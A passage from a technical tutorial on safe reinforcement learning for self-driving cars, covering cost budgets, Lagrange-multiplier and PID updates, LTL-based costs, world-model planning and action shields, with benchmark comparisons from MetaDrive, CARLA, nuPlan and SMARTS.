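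The meaning of a budget depends on this choice. The table assumes ten steps a second and collisions that last half a second.

| What the budget permits on average | Budget of 1 | Budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in contact, at 1 per step | 0.1 seconds per drive | 2.5 seconds per drive |
| Half-second collisions, at 1 per step | one every five drives | five in every drive |
| Collisions, at 1 per crash | one in every drive | 25 in every drive |

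MetaDrive's safety benchmark uses a cost budget of 1. The three constrained algorithms all exceeded it in testing, with average costs from 1.71 to 1.90. Only a policy trained to copy recorded human driving stayed within the budget, with an average cost of 1.00, but it reached its destination in just 1% of drives.

A single budget can also hide which rule the car breaks. If each step in collision and each step over a lane marking has a cost of 1, an agent with a budget of 10 can spend 10 steps in collision and stay within budget, provided it never crosses a lane marking. Separate budgets for collisions and lane violations prevent this trade, but the designer then has to choose more limits. Weighting collisions more heavily within a single budget discourages the trade but doesn't rule it out.

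### A budget or strict priority

Some researchers reject any allowance for harm. Under lexicographic priority, the designer compares policies on safety first, and on progress only if they are equally safe. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues argue that this suits the principle of safety over performance. In their view, a budget is more flexible when some cost is acceptable, but it needs more complex algorithms and prior knowledge of the cost's range.

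Putting safety strictly ahead of progress works badly if safety means only the absence of collisions. Suppose passing a broken-down vehicle carries a 0.1% risk of a crash. A budget of 0.01 crashes per drive would let the car pass, but strict priority would make it stop. It would also keep the car parked if setting off carried any risk. In a continuous driving environment, two policies are almost never exactly equally safe, so progress would rarely affect which one is preferred.

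Mayoral-Macau and colleagues avoided this by including movement in their safety score. A stationary car loses 0.7 points a step, and the penalty disappears at 20 km/h. Their algorithm also permits small losses of safety early in training, then reduces this tolerance to zero, so that the agent explores before it can become too cautious. Both remedies are sensible, but the first requires the designer to weigh movement against danger inside the safety score, and strict priority was supposed to remove that sort of trade-off.

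### How ending the drive changes the incentives

Ending an episode at a crash penalizes the agent, because it loses everything it could have earned afterwards. In the formula 165/(160 + F), the 160 is this loss, made up of 150 points for the remaining road and 10 for arriving. The loss shrinks as the agent nears its destination, so the agent has less reason to be careful there. A crash at 290 m, for example, forfeits only 20 points.

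In MetaDrive's safety benchmark, the episode continues after a collision. The car can hit the broken-down vehicle, push past it and still collect all 310 points, because the penalty of 5 applies only when a crash ends the episode. Only the cost records the collision. Repeated or prolonged contact adds to that cost, which makes a cost budget meaningful. Continuing also lets the agent practise what to do after a collision, but it can produce strange training experience, such as long stretches of driving pressed against an obstacle.

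If the reward deducts points as time passes, a car can score better by ending the drive early. According to details collected by Knox and colleagues, the reward in Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) deducted 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, with a time limit of 50 seconds. A car that stood still until time ran out lost 50 points, while one that crashed straight away lost little more than 10, because the crash also stopped the deductions.

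Ending an episode when the car leaves its route can also prevent good driving. Roach, a widely used CARLA agent, was trained with a rule that ended the drive when the car moved more than 3.5 m from a lane chosen in advance by a route planner. CARLA's lanes are about 4 m wide, so moving fully into the next lane to pass a broken-down vehicle would end the drive unless the planned route already allowed for it. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach often changed lanes at the planner's chosen spots and collided with cars already there. Their own agent can stray up to 30 m, which is enough to change lanes freely but not to take a wrong turning.

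Episodes that continue for too long cause a different problem. The nuPlan simulator runs every clip for 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Agents rewarded only for progress had no reward left to lose once they finished, and Jaeger and colleagues found that they drove aggressively and paid less attention to avoiding collisions. The team added a bonus for every step without a serious infraction, for a total of up to 60 of the 100 available points. By that formula, a car that never moves but survives the clip earns 60 points, which leaves at most 40 to reward driving.

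### Turning traffic rules into costs

Some traffic rules depend on what happened earlier. When a car crosses the line at a stop sign, its speed at that moment doesn't show whether it stopped first, so a cost computed only from the car's current state can't be used to distinguish a legal crossing from an illegal one.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. It combines simple true-or-false statements with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). "Never collide" becomes G(not collision). The stop-sign rule becomes (not cross) U stopped, meaning the car doesn't cross the line until it has stopped.

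Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn these formulas into costs with a method called PPO-LTL. A program converts each rule into a monitor, a small machine with a few possible states. For the stop sign, it would work like this:

1. The monitor starts in a "not yet stopped" state, and the simulator tells it at each step whether the car has stopped or crossed the line.
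2. If the car stops, the monitor moves to a "may cross" state.
3. If the car crosses before stopping, the monitor moves to a "violated" state and issues a cost, with a larger cost for more important rules.
4. The agent receives the monitor's state along with its usual observation. Otherwise, two identical moments could have different costs for reasons the agent can't detect.

No finite drive can break a rule containing "eventually", because a car that hasn't reached its goal might still do so. PPO-LTL therefore keeps adding a cost until the car reaches the goal. The learning algorithm gives each rule its own cost limit and adjustable penalty weight.

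Formal rules can still be wrong, and the monitor would enforce a wrong rule exactly as written. Zhang and colleagues offer G(intersection → F green) as an example, meaning that whenever the car is in an intersection, the light is green then or later. A car that runs a red light satisfies this formula as long as the light eventually turns green. A better version would be G(red → ((not enter) U green)), which requires a car facing a red light to stay out of the intersection until the light turns green.

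The CARLA experiment only weakly supports the method. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps in one town, with three random seeds. The table shows averages and the spread across seeds.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% ± 0.8 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% ± 5.1 |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% ± 10.7 |
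| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% ± 3.7 |

The stricter version cut the collision rate by 45% compared with plain PPO, but the spreads overlap and no method completed a quarter of the route. Its raw collision count was also much higher, at 154.3 compared with 8.0 for plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar count, 164.3, as evidence that a rival method drove recklessly.

It is also unclear how much the temporal part contributed. The team removed rules one at a time, but those rules covered only collisions, leaving the track and crossing lane markings, which a simulator can detect from a single moment. A variant with only a collision cost and a loose limit completed 26.9% of the route on average, more than either version of PPO-LTL, though its results varied widely between seeds. The monitors added less than 1% to the training time in CARLA. A fairer test of the temporal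 part would use stop signs and traffic lights, with agents that can already complete most of a route.

### The case for a simple reward

Designers could respond to all these difficulties by adding more terms. Jaeger and colleagues argue for the opposite. Their agent, CaRL, earns reward only for completing its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100. Each factor p lies between 0 and 1 and falls below 1 when the car breaks a minor rule. The factor is 0 for driving on the wrong side of the road and 0.5 for a predicted collision. For speeding, it falls gradually and reaches 0 at 8 km/h over the limit. Serious infractions end the drive. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else.

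Because the factors multiply progress, a stationary car earns nothing. Roach's reward instead adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction, so a car standing at a red light earns the full speed reward for matching its target speed of zero. Some Roach agents learned to wait through green lights for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing so, but Jaeger and colleagues show one that still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light.

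They compared the two rewards on CARLA routes, using a driving score from 0 to 100 that multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions. The results depended on the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over in each update. With 256 steps, Roach's reward scored 34 and the simple one 21. With 1,024 steps, Roach's reward fell to 2 while the simple one rose to 38. Larger mini-batches make it practical to spread training over many simulators, so the team increased the mini-batch size to 16,384 steps and the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples. The score rose from 31 to 64, compared with 22 for Roach as originally designed.

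Jaeger and colleagues attribute the collapse to a local optimum in which, on many routes, the car doesn't drive. That fits the behaviour they describe, but the Roach agent was only starting to learn to accelerate when training ended. Larger mini-batches probably meant fewer updates from the same amount of data, so longer training might have overcome the collapse. The team also tested CaRL in the towns where it had trained, and a rule-based driver with advance knowledge of each hazard scored higher, at 73.

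The case for a simple reward is less clear in nuPlan. The simple reward scored 91.3 out of 100 in replayed traffic. The score rose to 93.9 when the team added terms for near misses, comfort and speed to the progress reward, weighted them all as the benchmark does, and doubled the training data. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions barely changed, from 97.4 to 97.2, so the gain came mostly from other components, including comfort. The team doesn't recommend this version in general because early tests in CARLA went worse. In nuPlan, the car starts each clip at a human driver's speed, so the agent can't begin by learning to stand still.

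CaRL's reward also fails Knox and colleagues' second check. On the blocked lane, staying parked earns 0 and stopping at 145 m earns 48.3. Driving into the vehicle earns about 46, after the near-miss factor halves the points for the last 20 m. Passing earns close to 100, so trying to pass has a higher expected reward than stopping unless a crash is roughly 95% likely. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small because a large T could teach a policy early in training not to drive.

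Jaeger and colleagues want the right drive to score highest, and under their reward a complete drive without infractions does. Knox and colleagues also want the reward to rank imperfect driving correctly. If training produces a policy that can nearly always pass safely, the small penalty does little harm. If the agent still crashes in one attempt out of ten, it scores better under CaRL's reward by trying every time. A designer can keep the simple reward for progress and limit crashes with a separate cost budget, provided the learning algorithm can keep the agent within that budget.

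## Training the agent to stay within a cost budget

To keep an agent within its cost budget, most algorithms penalize cost and adjust the size of the penalty as the agent learns. In MetaDrive's safety benchmark, this nearly halved the best driving agent's collision cost, but the cost still exceeded the budget on new roads.

### Turning the budget into a price

Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The Lagrangian method combines them into one score:

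$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit of cost. The task is now to find the policy with the highest score when λ is chosen to make each policy's score as low as possible. If a policy is over budget, the bracketed term is positive, so raising λ lowers the score without limit. If a policy is within budget, its score is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain reward. The best policy is therefore the one with the most reward among those within budget, which is also the solution to the original problem.

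No program can compare every policy, so the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The agent drives some episodes with its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. With λ fixed, the algorithm shifts the policy slightly towards a higher value of J_R − λJ_C.
3. With the policy fixed, it updates the multiplier from the measured average cost Ĵ_C, using a step size α:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

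The multiplier λ stops changing only when the measured cost equals the budget, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the budget. The procedure does not guarantee that training will reach either condition.

Step 2 also has to work out which actions caused the cost. If the car hits the broken-down vehicle at decision 75, its mistake was probably failing to steer 20 decisions earlier. Algorithms trace this with a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the future cost from each state. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, train theirs to satisfy

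$$V^c(s_t) \approx c_{t+1} + \gamma V^c(s_{t+1})$$

where γ, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. Over many drives, a collision raises the estimates for earlier and earlier states. The algorithm can then compute an action's cost advantage, which is how much more future cost it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It subtracts λ times this number from the matching advantage for reward. An action that gains 2 points of reward and adds 0.5 to the expected cost is worth taking at a price of 3, but not at a price of 5.

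### Five updates of the multiplier

Suppose the budget is 1, the step size is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at 0. The agent's measured cost falls from 5 to 0.5 over five updates.

| Measured cost | Excess over budget | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 0.35 |

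On MetaDrive's reward scale, 0.40 is a low price. A step in collision costs the agent as much as losing 40 cm of progress.

How large the multiplier λ must be depends on what the agent has already learned to do. Suppose the car can push past the broken-down vehicle, as MetaDrive's benchmark allows, with five steps of contact. Pushing then scores 310 − 5λ, passing without contact scores 310, and stopping scores 145, so passing without contact is best for any positive λ. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to change lanes can only push or stop, and pushing scores higher until λ exceeds 33. At a steady cost of 5, λ rises by 0.20 per update and takes 165 updates to reach 33.

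The multiplier falls far more slowly than it rises. Cost can't go below zero, so with a budget of 1 the multiplier never falls by more than 0.05 per update. If the agent learned to change lanes just as the multiplier reached 33, the multiplier would need at least 660 updates to return to zero.

### Why the multiplier lags, and how to steady it

The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it responds late. In the table it peaks when the cost has already dropped to 2, and it is still at 0.35 after two measurements at half the budget. Training with a multiplier that is still high from past excesses makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Its cost stays low, the multiplier falls, the agent takes more risks, and the cost exceeds the budget again before the multiplier has recovered. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a library of safe-learning algorithms,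 shows these swings in PPO with a Lagrange multiplier over ten million training steps. It attributes them to the difficulty of choosing a good starting value and step size.

A PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, reduces the swings by adding two faster signals:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_I I + K_P P + K_D D)$$

I is the running total of the excess and never drops below zero. P is the latest excess, and D is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Using only the I term gives the ordinary update.

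With K_I and K_P both at 0.05, the five measurements above give multipliers of 0.40, 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.325. Compared with the ordinary multiplier, this one starts higher, peaks one update sooner and is lower by the time the agent is within budget. The D term has no effect while the cost is falling. Suppose the next measurement is 0.9, up from 0.5 but still within budget. The ordinary multiplier drops from 0.35 to 0.345. With K_D also at 0.05, the PID multiplier rises from 0.325 to 0.36, before the agent has exceeded the budget. The drawback is that the D term also reacts to chance jumps in the measured cost, which can occur because collisions are rare.

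In OmniSafe's tests, a PID version of PPO had much smaller extremes than the ordinary Lagrangian version. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives the full PID procedure, with gains of 0.1 for P and 0.01 each for I and D. The line for I adds up rises in cost instead of excesses over the budget, which is probably a misprint and worth checking before copying the procedure.

### Constrained policy optimization and fixed penalties

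Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost budget directly to each policy update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty weight on cost. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the best predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. If the result fails a check against the data, CPO tries a smaller change. Huang and colleagues note that the method needs a lot of computation.

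CPO comes with a theorem about how far a single update can overshoot. If the estimates are exact and the update can satisfy the constraint, then

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here J_C is the discounted cost, δ limits the distance between the two policies, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With the settings in MetaDrive's benchmark, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε. An ε of 0.01 therefore allows the cost to exceed a budget of 1 by up to 14. The theorem shows why small steps help, but it guarantees very little about a particular car.

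A designer can also fix the price in advance. Reward shaping subtracts a set amount for every unit of cost, while an exact penalty charges only for cost above the limit:

$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that a state-by-state version of this penalty has the same optimal policy as the Lagrangian method. The proof assumes that an optimal policy and multipliers exist, and that κ is at least the largest multiplier.

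For an agent that can only push or stop, that multiplier is 33. With a budget of 1, the agent can push in one drive out of five. Each further drive in which it pushes gains 165 points and adds 5 to the cost, so if the penalty weight κ is below 33, the agent scores best by pushing every time. Zhang and colleagues say the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate, and they used κ = 5 on all their tasks because it worked. In a state where every action leads to a crash, there may be no finite κ that is large enough.

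The main advantage of a fixed penalty coefficient κ is that it can't oscillate. In OmniSafe's comparison, P3O, a penalty version of PPO, earned slightly less reward than the Lagrangian version, but its cost fluctuated less and exceeded the limit less often.

### MetaDrive's safe-exploration benchmark

For its safety benchmark, *MetaDrive* trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps on generated maps with obstacles and a cost limit of 1, then tested it on unseen maps. The paper repeated each run with five random seeds.

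PPO learns only from its latest drives, while SAC also reuses older ones. The team trained two versions of each, one with reward shaping and one with a Lagrange multiplier. A PID controller adjusted SAC's multiplier. They also tested CPO and two offline methods, which learned only from 36,000 recorded steps of human driving. Behaviour cloning copies the human's actions, and conservative Q-learning estimates which recorded actions lead to high reward.

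The last column below divides cost by reward. MetaDrive gives a reward of about one point per metre, so this is roughly the cost per 100 m driven.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 327.1 ± 7.3 | 3.38 ± 0.60 | 80.1% ± 4.0 | 1.03 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 197.3 ± 16.2 | 3.33 ± 0.68 | 20.7% ± 5.2 | 1.69 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 324.2 ± 14.5 | 1.90 ± 0.44 | 71.4% ± 10.3 | 0.59 |
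| PPO, Lagrangian | 269.5 ± 22.5 | 1.82 ± 0.33 | 47.7% ± 11.4 | 0.68 |
| CPO | 194.1 ± 108.9 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 21.0% ± 29.0 | 0.88 |
| Behaviour cloning | 101.6 ± 16.1 | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 1% ± 3 | 0.98 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 156.4 ± 31.9 | 6.82 ± 5.1 | 11% ± 7 | 4.36 |

The multiplier cut SAC's cost by 44% and its reward by less than 1%, but the success rate fell by nearly nine percentage points. This drop had little effect on the reward because arriving is worth only 10 points out of more than 300. For PPO, the multiplier improved all three measures.

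CPO had the lowest cost of the methods that learned by driving, but its cars didn't get far, and the Lagrangian version of SAC was safer over the same distance. CPO's success rate also varied so much that some runs must have learned very little. Behaviour cloning was the only method that stayed within budget, and it seems to have done so by driving less than a third as far as SAC with reward shaping, since the two had about the same cost per metre.

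The training curves show that SAC with reward shaping learned fastest, but its cost peaked while it was improving most quickly. The car had probably learned to drive fast enough to reach the obstacles before it learned to avoid them. The Lagrangian version improved without this peak and, according to *MetaDrive*, satisfied its constraint as it learned, but its cost on the unseen maps was almost twice the budget.

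### Limits on each state and on the next few steps

A budget of 1 limits only the average cost, so the best policy for the car that can only push or stop is to ram the vehicle in one drive out of five.

Zhang and colleagues argue that lowering the budget almost to zero works badly. Over drives of thousands of steps, the agent tends either to stop improving or to exceed the limit anyway, because one total for the whole drive does little to identify which actions were at fault. A separate limit on the cost of each step acts too late. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so starting to brake within the last 12 decisions before a collision cannot prevent it.

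Zhang and colleagues instead limit the expected future cost at every state the agent visits:

$$Q^c(s_t, a_t) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t$$

Q^c is the discounted future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and δ, the limit on Q^c, is 0.1. If γ is 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen 100 steps (ten seconds) ahead has a value of 0.37, so the limit rules out the action that leads to it. But a 10% chance of one step of contact right now has a value of 0.1, which is still allowed. The constraint also depends on the critic's estimate of Q^c, so it will allow dangerous actions if the critic underestimates the danger.

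LSTC, a method by Hu, Chen and colleagues, keeps the average budget and adds a check on the next five steps, or half a second at ten decisions a second. A separate network learns to give a path a positive number if any state on it breaks hand-written rules about speed, heading and time to collision. Because the rules cover time to collision, the check can flag a path as unsafe before a collision happens. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

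Hu and colleagues trained their agents on 20 MetaDrive maps and tested them on 20 others. Their cost also counts leaving the lane.

| Method | Success rate | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% ± 19 | 15.25 ± 6.11 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 63% ± 12 | 2.56 ± 0.89 |
| Exact penalty | 73% ± 5 | 4.29 ± 0.71 |
| LSTC | 91% ± 11 | 1.31 ± 1.02 |

The comparison with Lagrangian PPO is the most informative because LSTC uses the same base algorithm and average constraint. The five-step check appears to have improved both success and safety, perhaps because it helps the algorithm identify which actions led to trouble. In separate tests, however, the exact-penalty agent had lower costs than LSTC at roundabouts (0.60 against 0.88) and intersections (0.46 against 0.64), but it arrived less often. Hu and colleagues attribute LSTC's higher costs to other vehicles running into their car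 while it waits to give way.

Under the published training rule, a checking network that outputs 0 for every path has no error on safe or unsafe paths, but its constraint would never take effect. The results suggest that training didn't produce such a network, but anyone rebuilding the method should require a clear gap between the network's outputs for safe and unsafe paths.

### Planning in a learned world model

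An agent could also predict the consequences of its actions before it takes them. SafeDreamer learns a world model, a set of neural networks that predict the next state, reward and cost. One version plans at every decision:

1. It compresses the current observation into a short internal description.
2. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each.
3. If enough sequences are within the cost limit, it discards the others and ranks the rest by reward. If not, it ranks all of them by lowest cost.
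4. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, for six rounds in all.
5. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then starts again.

To apply the limit, SafeDreamer scales the predicted cost of the 15 steps up to a whole episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 2, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.03. For camera-based tasks, Huang and colleagues kept the limit above zero because the model predicts a tiny cost even in safe states, so a limit of zero would have made the planner reject every sequence.

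Fifteen steps cover only 1.5 seconds at ten decisions a second, so another version adds a cost critic and a PID multiplier to account for later danger. A third version avoids the slow planning by training an ordinary policy on imagined 15-step drives, and it also uses a multiplier. Huang and colleagues used the third version for their driving tests.

In MetaDrive, the agent reached its destination in 100% of tests with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 72% and an average cost of 14.1 for PPO with reward shaping. But there were only ten tests, all on the road the agent had trained on for four million steps, with other vehicles in new positions. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The result therefore isn't comparable with Lagrangian SAC's 71.4% success rate, which was achieved on unseen maps after an eighth of the training. The agent did learn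 a sensible habit of waiting when traffic ahead was dense and moving on once it thinned.

The evidence from a simple racing game is stronger in one respect, because the track changes every episode, but the game has no traffic. The cost is the number of steps on which a wheel skids. SafeDreamer's cost averaged 0.04, compared with 580 for the same kind of world model without a constraint, and its reward was less than 2% lower.

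*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents GTR2L, a method that uses a world model of traffic. The model first predicts what the surrounding vehicles will do, then takes that prediction as input to predict how they will respond to one another. GTR2L predicts less far ahead when its predictions are uncertain. The multiplier acts on a predicted risk that combines expected cost with uncertainty, so the penalty can rise before a collision occurs.

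Across four city scenarios in the traffic simulator SUMO, GTR2L succeeded in 96% of drives and collided in 4%, compared with 90% and 10% for Lagrangian SAC. GTR2L averaged 94 collisions during training, while Lagrangian SAC averaged 165. FNI-RL, which also uses a world model, averaged 101, so most of that reduction may come simply from having a world model. When GTR2L's model predicts high risk during testing, the program also randomly alters the chosen action, so the scores don't reflect the trained policy alone. In one busy scenario with traffic lights, a simple rule-based driver matched GTR2L's 3% collision rate, though it did far worse on a long mixed route.

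### Reusing old drives and weighing bad outcomes

Methods such as SAC need fewer drives because they reuse data from old ones, but they tend to underestimate cost. The policy moves towards actions with low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are too low. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this with COX-Q, an algorithm that uses several critics to each predict a range of possible future costs and then discards the lowest predictions.

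COX-Q also restricts how the agent experiments. While the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent tries actions that might earn more reward, but only as far as the limit allows. Once the estimated cost is over the limit, the agent tries only changes to its actions that should not raise the cost or lower the reward.

Li and colleagues tested the method in SMARTS, a driving simulator with reactive traffic, on overtaking, a left turn at an intersection, and a T-junction. They trained each policy for 512,000 steps per scenario, then ran it 2,000 times in that scenario. The table shows the combined results for all three scenarios.

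| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Time-outs in testing | Collisions and road departures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID multiplier | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC (experiments without a cost limit) | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions in testing and hardly ever ran out of time. CAL was safer during training, so the best method depends on whether training crashes matter. These results come from a single random seed, and the gap between 132 and 143 collisions is too small to mean much.

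No method came close to the cost limit of 0.01. Each unsafe event added a cost of 10, so the limit allowed about one event per 1,000 drives. COX-Q had 138 unsafe events in 6,000 drives, for an average cost of 0.23 per drive. Li and colleagues chose the limit to keep the agents under constant pressure to reduce cost. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't show that any of them can stay within a budget.

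Risk-sensitive methods train the agent to maximise the average of its worst outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), rather than the average of all outcomes. In the blocked-lane example with a crash penalty of 1,000, passing earns 310 points if it succeeds and −850 if it fails. If passing carries a 5% risk of a crash, it earns 252 on average, more than the 145 for stopping. But in the worst quarter of outcomes, one drive in five crashes, and the average is only 78. The risk-sensitive agent therefore stops. It would pass only if the risk were below about 3.6%, compared with 14% for an agent that maximises the average of all outcomes.

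*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RUDC, a method that maximises the average of the worst quarter of outcomes. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, its best version succeeded in 92.3% of drives and crashed or broke a traffic rule in 4.5%, compared with 74.5% and 12.4% for the Lagrangian baseline. In denser traffic than in training, the same version succeeded in 86.3% of drives and the baseline in 67.8%. But RUDC also uses a filter to correct dangerous actions, which it tightens when its critics disagree, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the worst-case objective.

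### Recognising when the constraint isn't working

Oscillation is easiest to see when the cost and the multiplier are plotted on the same graph. Under the ordinary update, the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks after the cost does. The average cost over training can equal the budget even while the cost swings between zero and twice that amount, and the quality of the final policy depends on when training stops. OmniSafe measures the worst violation and how often the cost stays below the limit, both of which an average would hide. A smaller step size, more drives per measurement or a PID controller should each reduce the oscillation.

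An overly cautious agent looks successful on a graph of cost, but its caution shows in the time-outs, success rate and speed. In overtaking, ORAC collided in 97 of 2,000 test drives and COX-Q in 99, but ORAC also timed out in 887. In the intersection tests by Li and colleagues, a method with a separate recovery policy froze in 42% of drives. The multiplier helps the designer find the cause. If it is still high long after the cost fell below the budget, it is probably falling too slowly. If it is zero and the car still doesn't move, the constraint isn't the cause, and the designer should look at the reward or at how the agent explores.

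If the agent's cost never exceeds the budget, the multiplier stays at zero throughout training. This happens, for example, when drives end at the first collision and the budget is 25. Training one agent without the constraint tests for this, because if its cost is already below the budget, the budget has no effect. A multiplier that keeps rising without levelling off suggests that the agent can't meet the budget with what it has learned so far. Some programs cap the multiplier, as SafeDreamer's PID version does at 0.1, and the graph then shows a flat line at the cap that is easy to mistake for convergence.

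## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent learns

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its safety limit, so the agent has to crash before the penalty for crashing becomes large. Shields and guardians intervene earlier, checking each action before the car carries it out. They can prevent nearly all crashes in training, but because the agent never experiences the consequences of the blocked actions, it may drive dangerously once the protection is removed.

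### Building a shield on a small grid

The simplest kind of shield needs a model with a finite list of states and actions and the probability of each next state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one. The designer first states a safety property, such as "the car never collides". A program then computes the risk of every action a in every state s:

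$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m(s'), \qquad m(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a collision} \\ \min_{a} \text{risk}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here m(s) is the chance of a collision from state s if the car drives as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits an action only if its risk is no higher than a threshold the designer chooses.

For the blocked lane, divide the road into 10 m cells and time into one-second steps, and let the car drive at 0, 10 or 20 m/s. In each step the car first covers the distance for its current speed, and then its action takes effect. Braking lowers the speed by 10 m/s. Changing lanes works nine times out of ten, and otherwise another driver closes the gap and the car stays in its lane at the same speed. The free lane counts as safe. At 20 m/s, the risks are:

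| Distance to the vehicle | Brake | Keep speed | Change lanes | Permitted at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| 50 m | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Brake or change lanes |
| 40 m | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Brake |
| 30 m | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Change lanes, as the least risky action |
| 20 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing helps |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At 20 m, the car hits the vehicle whatever it does. At 30 m, it is too late to brake, and a lane change fails one time in ten. Keeping speed at 50 m takes the car to 30 m, so that action has a risk of 0.1. Changing lanes at 50 m leaves the car in that position only if the attempt fails, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

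The threshold limits the risk of one action followed by the safest possible driving, but not the risk of a whole drive. A car that passes 20 such obstacles, changing lanes at 50 m each time, has about an 18% chance of crashing at least once.

The shield's safety also depends on how accurate its model is. The grid car needs 30 m to stop from 20 m/s, slightly more than the 25 m a car braking at 8 m/s² needs, so the model is conservative. If the model applied braking before moving the car, the grid car would stop in 10 m, and the shield would let a real car get far too close. The program that converts real positions into cells must also be conservative, for example by rounding 47 m down to 40 m.

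*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty et al., 2026) builds shields of this kind for highway-env. The shield keeps a safe distance of 20 m and permits no risk. With two lanes and a variable speed, it is a table of 3,553 entries. Adding a third lane increases that to 232,216, which a laptop computed in about 50 seconds. The experiments measured the size of the shields and of the decision trees that explain them, not how well agents drove. The car's speed stays between 20 and 29 m/s, so it can't stop for a broken-down vehicle, and a shield built on this model can't guarantee safety in the blocked lane.

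### Removing an action or replacing it

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses (masking) or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it (replacement). When braking is the only safe action, a masked agent can only brake. Under replacement, the agent can choose to keep its speed, but the shield brakes instead. Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions, while replacement works with almost any algorithm. The shield can substitute a fixed emergency action, a random safe action or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

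*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced both versions for reinforcement learning. In one example, a car learned to drive round a block on a 480-by-480-pixel map without hitting the walls. Each shield took two seconds to build. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared masking, replacement and projection, which swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one. They tested five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. All three methods kept the agent safe, and replacement performed best on average. Training improved further when the agent lost reward each time the safety check intervened. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not carry over to driving.

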